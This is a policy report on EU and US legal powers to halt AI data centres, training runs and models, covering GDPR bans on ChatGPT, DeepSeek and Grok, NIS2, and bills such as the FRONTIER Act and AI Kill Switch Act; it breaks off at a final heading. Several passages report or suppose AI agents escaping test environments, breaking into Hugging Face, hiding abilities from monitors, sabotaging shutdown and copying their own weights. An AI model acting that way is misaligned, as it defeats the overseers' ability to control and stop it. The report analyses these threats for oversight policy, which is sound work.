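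If a developer rents a data centre in the United States, enforcement depends almost entirely on the developer complying. If its chatbot presented a serious risk and it ignored the AI Office's orders, the Office could turn to the host under Article 14(4)(k). An American host with no business in Europe could ignore the Office too. European internet providers might then have to block the website, but determined users would get round this.

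Even if the servers were in the EU, AI Office officials could not order the data centre operator to cut the power. Cloud contracts usually forbid unlawful use, however, so a host that learned of a formal decision against its customer could choose to suspend the service, which might well be quicker than a fine.

The powers are easiest to use against a cloud firm that has its own model. Google, for example, develops Gemini, sells it through its own cloud business and owns data centres in several EU countries. Because Google is the provider, the host and the owner of the building, it could not cite a contract with another company as a reason not to comply. An Article 93 request would still cover only the model, so other companies that rent machines in the same building, including rival AI developers, could carry on as before.

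When a marketplace hosts a model, the developer may have no access to the servers that run it. The developer could give the Commission access to an identical copy elsewhere, which would be enough for most tests of the model's capabilities but not for checking how well the marketplace protects the weights. Many marketplaces also offer a chat window where customers can try a model before buying. That window is arguably an AI system, with the marketplace as its provider, so a national authority could order the marketplace to close it, though paid access to the model would remain open.

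The hardest case is a model whose weights are public. Someone who downloads them is not a provider unless they modify the model heavily and put the result on the market. If a recruitment agency runs the weights in its own software, a national authority can inspect the agency and stop it from using an unlawful system. A hobbyist is mostly outside the Act, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If a criminal runs the weights privately on rented chips, there is no website to block, the original developer has no control, and the cloud firm probably doesn't know what its customer is doing. The Act offers very little against that person, so the police would have to rely on criminal law.

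## Which other European laws could stop a data centre or a training run?

EU privacy law comes closest to stopping a training run, and EU cybersecurity law comes closest to stopping a data centre. Neither lets an authority act just because a model is dangerous. A proposed law on cloud computing and AI is mainly meant to get more data centres built.

| Law | Who can act | Against whom | On what ground | Strongest order |
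|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | National data protection authority | A company that uses personal data, or one that handles the data for it | Unlawful use of personal data | A ban on processing the data |
| NIS2 Directive | National cybersecurity authority | Cloud and data-centre operators | Poor security or failure to report incidents | Binding instructions, then suspension of a certificate or authorisation |
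| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | National cloud authority | Cloud companies | Breach of the rules on "sovereign" cloud services | An order to end the breach |

### Banning the use of personal data

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a data protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing means almost anything a computer can do with information about identifiable people, including collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. Developers train frontier models on huge amounts of internet text, much of it about real people. The AI Act's exclusion for research and testing doesn't protect developers from such a ban, because that work must still comply with other EU law.

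The location of the servers matters less for a ban than for an inspection. The GDPR covers the activities of a company's EU offices even if the computing happens elsewhere, so a ban on a developer's Irish company could apply to a cluster in Texas. Article 58(2)(f) also doesn't specify who must receive the order. An authority could perhaps send it to the cloud firm that stores the training data, since the GDPR also regulates companies that handle personal data for others.

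### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

The Italian order against OpenAI was a temporary ban under this power. The president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued it alone as an urgent measure on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data leak at ChatGPT. The full board ratified it on 8 April. According to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023), the Garante objected mainly to the training, because it found no legal basis for collecting and keeping personal data on such a scale to train algorithms.

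With ChatGPT suspended in Italy, OpenAI asked the Garante to lift the order. The two sides met by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists them. Among other things, OpenAI had to

- explain how it trained its algorithms on people's data, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT;
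- let people in Italy object to that use;
- correct false output about a person, or erase the person's data if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data.

ChatGPT became available again in Italy after OpenAI met several conditions. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI also promised EU citizens a form for opting out of training. None of the conditions required OpenAI to pause a training run or to retrain or delete a model, and the model trained on the disputed data went back into service.

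The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment concerned the fine, not the 2023 ban, and left open whether the Garante had been right about the training.

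The case against DeepSeek moved even faster. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer how its chatbot handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy for people who already had accounts. On 30 January it imposed a ban with immediate effect.

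The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists DeepSeek's breaches: failing to clarify the main aspects of its data use, publishing its privacy policy only in English, storing data in China without the required safeguards and appointing no representative in the EU. The order calls the ban "definitive", although the Garante had not finished its investigation. Violating the ban is a criminal offence in Italy and can also lead to a GDPR fine. DeepSeek had 60 days to appeal.

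The Garante issued its ban two days after questioning DeepSeek. Under the AI Act, the Commission would normally have to give a model provider ten working days just to comment. But the Garante's order covers only the data of people in Italy, and only within the DeepSeek service. Romano notes in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* that DeepSeek develops open-source models. An Italian company that had already downloaded the weights could keep running them, because the order binds only the two DeepSeek companies it names. DeepSeek could also keep training new models in China.

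### Grok in Ireland

The Irish case was more directly about training. From 7 May 2024 the social media platform X used its European users' public posts to train its AI tool, Grok. On 8 August Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the court, in urgent cases, to order a company to suspend, restrict or stop processing personal data. No lead authority in Europe had taken such action before, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024).

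X had not introduced extra protections for users until months after the processing began, and even then it did not offer them to everyone immediately. The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, accepted that the matter was therefore urgent. Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data* reported X's claim that it might not be able to offer its platform in Europe at all if the regulator won.

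X agreed the same day to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X made that agreement permanent, and the court struck out the case without deciding it.

So a European regulator has already made a developer stop training on particular data, which is more than the Commission has done under the AI Act. But X's promise covered only about twelve weeks of posts and did not require it to stop training Grok on anything else. The regulator also went to court three months after the processing began, long after the 30-day training run in the earlier example would have ended.

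### What a ban could do to a training run

A ban on using certain data stops a training run only if the developer can't continue without it. If an authority bans the use of posts from one forum, the developer can remove them, go back to a copy of the model saved before it trained on them, and resume. If the posts are scattered throughout the dataset, no such copy exists and the developer may have to start again. A ban on all personal data would be far more disruptive, because nobody can reliably remove every reference to a person from trillions of words. Such a ban would barely affect a model trained entirely on synthetic mathematics problems.

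Stopping the run also doesn't undo what the model has learned. On the day the Grok case ended, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, the body of national data protection authorities, how the GDPR applies to developing and training models. In December 2024, the board accepted in its opinion that an authority could in some cases order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data, if that was proportionate. This goes further than Article 93 of the AI Act, which does not mention destroying weights. The developer would argue that a fine or a filter was enough, and would probably be right in most cases.

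The larger problem is that the GDPR's grounds for intervention have little to do with how dangerous a model is. If a lawfully trained model helps people make a pathogen, a data protection authority has no breach to act on. But it could ban training a harmless translation model on stolen medical records. An authority that used a minor privacy breach as a pretext to stop a dangerous model would have a weak case in court, because the ban must be proportionate to the breach.

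The regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office, such as Ireland, normally leads any cross-border case. In an emergency, another country's regulator can take its own measures, but only for its own territory and for no more than three months. DeepSeek had no EU office, so the Garante could act without waiting for another country's regulator.

### Cybersecurity orders to data centres

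The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, covers cloud and data-centre operators and is "fully focused on technical cybersecurity", according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Each member state applies the directive through its own law and its own authority.

Large operators generally count as "essential entities", the class with the strictest supervision. Under Article 32 of the directive (EUR-Lex), an authority can order an essential entity to stop breaching the directive, fix its security by a deadline and warn customers of a threat. The authority can also appoint an officer to monitor the company and give binding instructions on how to prevent or remedy a security incident.

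Those instructions are the closest EU law comes to a power to halt a facility. In the earlier example of intruders copying a frontier model's weights from a data centre near Dublin, the Commission could only approach the model's provider. Under NIS2, the authority could instruct the data-centre operator to disconnect the affected machines. It would normally have to send preliminary findings and wait for comments, but it can skip the wait if waiting would hinder immediate action against an incident. The instruction would have to be proportionate, so it would probably cover one cluster rather than the whole building.

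The power to suspend an authorisation would probably achieve less, although it sounds stronger. An authority can use it only after milder orders have failed and the operator has missed a further deadline, and must lift the suspension once the operator fixes the problem. There may also be no authorisation to suspend, because NIS2 requires operators to register but does not create a licence to run a data centre. Many cloud firms hold security certificates and could lose customers if one were suspended, but their machines would keep running. At the same stage, the authority can ask a court to bar the chief executive temporarily from managing the company, which might get a quicker response.

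Smaller operators that count only as "important entities" face binding instructions but not suspension, and authorities supervise them only once there is evidence of a problem. The maximum fine must be at least the higher of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and the higher of €7 million or 1.4% for important ones. Member states can add daily penalties to make an operator end a breach. The Commission has no clear power to impose such penalties on a model provider.

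Two features of NIS2 make it awkward to use against AI developers. First, its preamble excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes, so a developer that trains models in its own data centre and sells no cloud services may not count as a data-centre operator. Second, the authority in charge is normally in the country of the operator's main EU office, which may not be where the data centre is. That authority can ask its counterpart in the data centre's country to inspect or act, and the counterpart can refuse only on limited grounds such as national security.

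Most importantly, the trigger for action under NIS2 is a security failure. If a model breaks out of its test environment and into the host's control systems, that is an incident, and the authority could order the host to isolate the model. If the model attacks an outside company from machines that are working as the host intended, the case for such an order is weaker, because the victim's security has failed but the host's may not have. If the model explains how to make a pathogen while running on secure servers, NIS2 does not cover it.

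### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on 18 November, still describes it as a proposal. The law is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Member states would designate "acceleration zones" where an operator would get its permits within 12 months of a complete application.

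The text gives no authority the power to stop a facility because of the AI inside it. Article 14(4) would let the Commission withdraw a data centre's status as a "strategic project", for example if the application contained false information. The operator would lose the benefits of that status but could keep the data centre running.

Article 26 would let national authorities order a cloud company to end an infringement, inspect its premises and impose daily penalties. These powers serve a scheme that grades cloud services on how well they resist foreign control, so that public bodies know which ones they may buy. Authorities could issue an order against a company for lying about its ownership to get a better grade, but not for hosting a dangerous model. The preamble also excludes AI systems and their underlying models from the definition of a cloud service.

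Parliament and the Council can still change the text, and some of the political pressure is for fewer data centres. Wade (2026), in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom*, reports that thousands of people marched in Dublin in early November to demand a moratorium on new large projects. Such a moratorium would not affect data centres that are already running.

The proposal treats a foreign government's power to halt computing as a danger. Under Article 18, cloud companies controlled by a non-EU country could qualify for the second-highest grade only if that country cannot force them to "degrade or disrupt" their service. A non-EU country that gave its government the power to shut down computing facilities might therefore make it harder for its cloud companies to sell to European public bodies.

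## What powers to halt computing facilities have been proposed in the United States?

Very few American proposals would let a government halt a computing facility, and none of those has become law. Most proposals would let an official stop a developer or an AI model instead. The bill that deals most directly with data centres would stop companies from building and upgrading them but would leave existing ones running. The clearest power to shut down hardware already in use is in model legislation that a think tank published in 2024.

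| Proposal | What it applies to | Who could act | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's model bill (2024) | Facility, developer and model | The President | A national security emergency involving AI | Think-tank draft |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Developer and facility, but with no government halt order | No official | None | Vetoed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developer | Energy Department | Failure to submit a model for testing | In a Senate committee |
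| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (2026) | Facility, but only building work | No official, because it applies automatically | The bill becoming law | In a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Developer | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Model | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | Introduced in the House |
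| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Model | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Draft, which Anthropic plans to revise |

The four federal bills in the table will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### A ban on building data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026. The bill opens with a long list of findings, mostly quotes from technology executives on the dangers of AI. Section 3 contains the moratorium.

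Section 3(a) defines an AI data centre as all the buildings, equipment and other stationary items, such as server racks, on one site or on connected sites under common control. The site must also meet one of two tests. Either companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale" (a term the bill does not define), or it has a power capacity above 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

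A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need roughly 13 megawatts before cooling. That is below the power threshold, but the cluster would probably count anyway because it trains models at scale. A large supercomputer for weather research could also count, even if it never ran an AI model.

Under section 3(b), construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed" once the bill becomes law, which would stop half-finished projects as well as new ones. The bill does not define upgrading, but it treats racks as part of the data centre, so it would probably forbid companies to replace old chips with faster ones. It does not restrict operation, so a company with a finished data centre could still start training a more dangerous model there.

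The rest of section 3(b) sets the conditions for ending the moratorium. Congress must first pass laws under which the federal government approves AI products before release and workers share in the economic gains. New data centres must not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and local communities must be able to reject them. One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium. However, one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions.

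Section 3(c) makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for monitoring. The Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, including its energy use, water use, noise and wages. The Secretary could also issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. But the section sets no fines and gives no express power to order a builder to stop. If a company kept building, the government would probably have to ask a court for an injunction.

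Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The ban would start immediately, before the United States had passed such laws itself.

The sponsors mainly argue that the bill would slow AI development to give democracy a chance to catch up (Sen. Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the House version, also points to surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills.

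Critics expect the investment to move abroad. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026) names Canada and Australia as likely destinations, and notes that some of the executives quoted in the bill would support a pause only if other countries paused too. Section 4 partly addresses this objection, since it would be hard to get American chips for a new data centre in Canada. But Section 4 would also hurt close allies and give them a strong reason to buy chips made without American technology.

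The moratorium would limit the industry's computing power a few years from now. It would not help in an emergency, because it does not let officials stop a particular model or training run.

The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to an Associated Press report carried in WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The idea has more support at the state and local level. *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill* reports that at least 12 states and several municipalities had similar proposals by the time the Senate bill appeared.

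### Emergency powers over hardware

The strongest proposal was a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published in April 2024. Outside groups draft model bills in the hope that a legislator will introduce them. *RTFB*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), goes through the bill section by section.

The bill would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems into levels of concern. For a "high-concern" system, a company would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the deployment. Each hardware permit would cover one specific collection of machines, and the company would have to apply again before changing it substantially. Reviewers would consider how well the company checked its customers and protected the machines against hackers and thieves. A panel of three would normally decide within 60 days, and the applicant could appeal the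 decision to a board and then to a court.

Under Section 16, the President could declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security for up to a year, and only Congress could allow a longer one. During the emergency, the President could suspend permits, limit access to hardware, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium. Suspending a data centre's hardware permit would be a facility-level halt, because the operator could no longer lawfully use that hardware for high-concern AI. Anyone who ignored an emergency order without taking the steps in their power to comply would commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

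In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, argued that narrow rules and emergency backstops would let people enjoy AI's benefits while reducing catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz supported the emergency powers, arguing that a president who believes an AI project is about to cause a disaster cannot realistically wait for Congress to pass a law.

Mowshowitz was less comfortable with the permits, because reviewers could consider an applicant's reputation, which would let them favour established companies or punish ones the government disliked. Jules Robins, who also read the bill, worried that developers might learn to train a frontier model without gathering specialised chips in one place, in which case powers over hardware would miss the most dangerous projects. Mowshowitz expected such distributed training to remain inefficient for some time,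 which seems a fair answer for the largest models, though not a permanent one.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Companies would probably challenge any of the halt powers described here on free speech or due process grounds.

The Center for AI Policy's revised text, *Model Legislation* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits but keeps the hardware monitoring and the emergency powers. No member of Congress appears to have introduced either version.

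### California's shutdown switch

California's Senate Bill 1047 came much closer to becoming law. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to stop training and shut down every copy they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines those customers were using.

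Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a company that broke the bill's rules, and a court could have granted an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown just because a model was dangerous. The bill's duty on cluster operators would still have solved a practical problem, because an order to halt one customer's work is of little use if the operator cannot separate that customer's machines from everyone else's.

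Supporters saw the switch as a basic precaution for models that might escape control. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller models in risky settings could be just as dangerous, so the law might have given the public a false sense of security. This is a reasonable criticism of the bill's threshold, but a weak argument against being able to turn off the largest models.

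The state laws that passed impose lighter requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks and includes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among its examples. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) describes its duties as transparency obligations for large developers. No state appears to have given an official the power to halt a running AI facility.

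Some federal bills would regulate data centres without creating a clear power to halt them. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* defined a "covered data center" partly by the maximum computing capacity of its machines, but lapsed when that Congress ended. More recently, Senator Mark Warner proposed a tax on data centres with new disclosure and enforcement rules, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. His package would also give the government compulsory access to frontier models before release.

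### Orders to a developer

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold for coverage is 10^26 training operations, ten times the European one. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a minimum fine of $1 million a day for non-compliance.

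The bill would hold back an untested model, but it contains no emergency power over data centres. The argument for compulsory testing is that voluntary commitments let a developer withhold its most worrying model from testing. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the Energy Department no formal regulatory oversight of developers, but objects that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would be regulation in practice and would be certain to grow.

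The *FRONTIER Act*, the leading federal AI safety bill, goes much further. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July 2026. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

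- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The "imminent" requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A developer would object that this reading ignores the word's ordinary meaning, and a court might well agree.

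Because the power covers development, the Secretary could stop a training run, but it is unclear how early. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the developer could argue that no such model exists until the run passes that threshold. On 100,000 H100 chips working at half their peak speed, that would happen on the twenty-fourth day. The government could reply that the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun to train a frontier model.

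The order goes to the developer, but it could also bind the company that owns the data centre. It covers the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. A cloud firm that knowingly kept a forbidden training run going would probably be covered, and would then face the same penalties. Of the bills now in Congress, this one comes closest to creating a power over a running facility, but the cloud firm would only have to stop the forbidden work and could keep serving its other customers.

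In an emergency, the Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent. If the developer requests a hearing on the last day allowed and the Secretary takes the maximum time at each step, the case would run as follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
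| 10 | The developer requests a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary would have five days after the hearing decision to issue a final order. Each renewal would last up to 90 days and require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

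A court could suspend a provisional order before the final order was issued only on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington could set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A wilful violation could also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using that section's powers. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a Commerce Department export control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If the department used export controls that way on catastrophic-risk grounds after the Act passed,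 Anthropic could ask a court to block them.

Supporters like the combination of federal power and uniform rules. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* calls the emergency authority a unique provision. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office, prefers one clear set of standards to fifty different state laws.

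A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the office that would run the system. This could weaken the emergency power, because the Secretary would need experts who can judge a technical threat in days. Licensed evaluators would help, but only the very largest developers would have to hire one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

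In the autumn, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Shutting down a model

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Large AI companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", which includes

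- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, for example when a system gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

The Secretary could act only after one of these had happened, even if nobody had been hurt. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack on Hugging Face was part of a test. The government's best reply would have been that the models' behaviour was no longer part of the test once they had left the controlled environment.

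The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Developing the system must also have taken computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations at half the chip's peak speed. The threshold in operations would rise as computing became cheaper.

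A cloud firm that sells access to another company's model could meet all these conditions, so the Secretary might be able to send it an order directly. A firm that only rents out machines probably could not receive one, because it does not operate the AI on them. The bill may also not cover a developer training a new model until that model goes on sale, because before then it has no customers and earns nothing.

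The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Officials would verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for disobeying the order and $2 million a day for not having a working shutdown switch.

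Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Supporters also argue that control helps the industry. In *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, published by Rep. Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. The same page reports the Trump administration's view that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive.

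TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* suggests that the bill could make businesses that depend on these models more afraid of losing control of an important asset. The bill partly addresses this by requiring orders to be proportionate and telling officials to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model down or switching to an earlier version.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico covered on 16 October 2026, would involve a judge before the government could block a model. The judge would sit in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico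 Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

The thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition the court with its own detailed case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. A developer that disobeyed the resulting order could be held in contempt.

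Anthropic called the draft a set of "sensible policies" that Congress should act on. Hashim attributes the draft partly to the government's treatment of Anthropic, and a court would certainly be a stronger check on an official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons. But the department would have to assemble its evidence before it could stop anything, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could issue a provisional order first and defend it afterwards.

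Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This wording would give the developer's lawyers more to argue about while the model kept running, although a judge who had just found an imminent catastrophic risk would be very unlikely to ignore it.

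Critics also object to letting evaluators work without a licence, since they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Another objection is that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. However, Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

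After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 20 October 2026). He also suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other objections.

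## How would the European and American approaches handle the same emergency?

A power to halt a data centre would usually work faster than anything the Commission can do, and could be used before a model is on sale. The EU powers would do less harm to bystanders. Neither approach would help much against a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The EU powers are in force, while the American facility-level power is only a proposal. Its clearest version is in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, which would let the President cut off access to hardware in an emergency. Green-Lowe wrote that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, which suggests the new agency could act before the President approves. Senator Sanders's moratorium would not help in any of the cases below, because it leaves finished data centres running.

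In the first three cases, an American developer rents part of a large data centre in the United States, and other companies use the rest. The Commission would have to deal with the developer, but the President could also act against the company that runs the machines.

| Emergency | Approach | Evidence needed | Earliest effect | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model on sale helps with an attack | EU | An evaluation or an apparent breach, unless Article 93 allows withdrawal without either | Days if urgent, months if an evaluation comes first | The model outside the EU |
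| | Facility halt | A national security risk | Same day | The model in any data centre the order misses |
| An agent escapes during testing | EU | A breach, and a reason why the Act covers the model | Probably months | The agent, unless the developer stops it |
| | Facility halt | A national security risk | Same day | Any copy the agent has made elsewhere |
| A training run looks dangerous | EU | Unclear, because most duties do not yet apply | Possibly never | The training run |
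| | Facility halt | A national security risk, based on a forecast | Same day | Nothing at that site, but saved copies survive |
| Public weights have spread | EU | As for a model on sale | Days for the official download | Every copy already downloaded |
| | Facility halt | A national security risk, and the location of a copy | Same day at a known site | Copies that nobody has found |

### A model on sale that helps with an attack

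Suppose a security firm shows that a popular model can guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid. If the Commission asked the developer to withdraw the model, the developer could quickly cut off European customers. This would hurt firms that had built products on the model, but not companies that only rented machines in the same data centre. However, the withdrawal would apply only in the EU, so an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a European grid.

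A facility halt would stop the model on the machines it covered, cutting off users everywhere who relied on them, including Europeans whose governments had no say in the decision. But developers serve popular models from many data centres and can move traffic between them, so the President would have to halt all of those sites, along with other customers' work there. It would be simpler to suspend the developer's deployment permit, which the same bill allows, so even under the strongest hardware proposal, it makes more sense in this case to restrict the product than to shut down the hardware.

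The FRONTIER Act targets developers, and a developer could object that the attack methods are already in published security research. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a catastrophic risk does not include the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, unless the source is another AI model. The AI Act has no express exception of this kind, but a provider could make a similar argument because a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.

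### An agent that escapes during testing

The incidents of summer 2026 show how slowly the EU powers can work. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the company's answers. Part of the delay is excusable because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August. The dispute over whether the Act covers such tests at all is a harder problem, because if the Commission must settle that question first, it cannot stop an attack that lasts a weekend.

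Disconnecting the cluster from the internet would stop the attack immediately if the agent still depended on those machines, and officials would not need to know which model was responsible. This is the strongest case for a facility-level power. The harm to other customers might be modest if the operator could isolate one group of machines.

Somebody still has to notice the escape, and OpenAI's monitoring apparently missed its models' behaviour for about two months. The agent may also have left the original data centre. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers future systems that could acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Halting the original data centre would come too late to stop such a system. Barnett thinks even attempts to shut down the global internet might fail.

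The American bills aimed at companies would be less useful in this emergency than their sponsors suggest. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited OpenAI's incident in support of it, but Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that the bill's exception for structured testing would apparently exempt an identical event. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk has no such exception, but a break-in to steal test answers might well not cause enough harm to meet it.

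### A training run in progress

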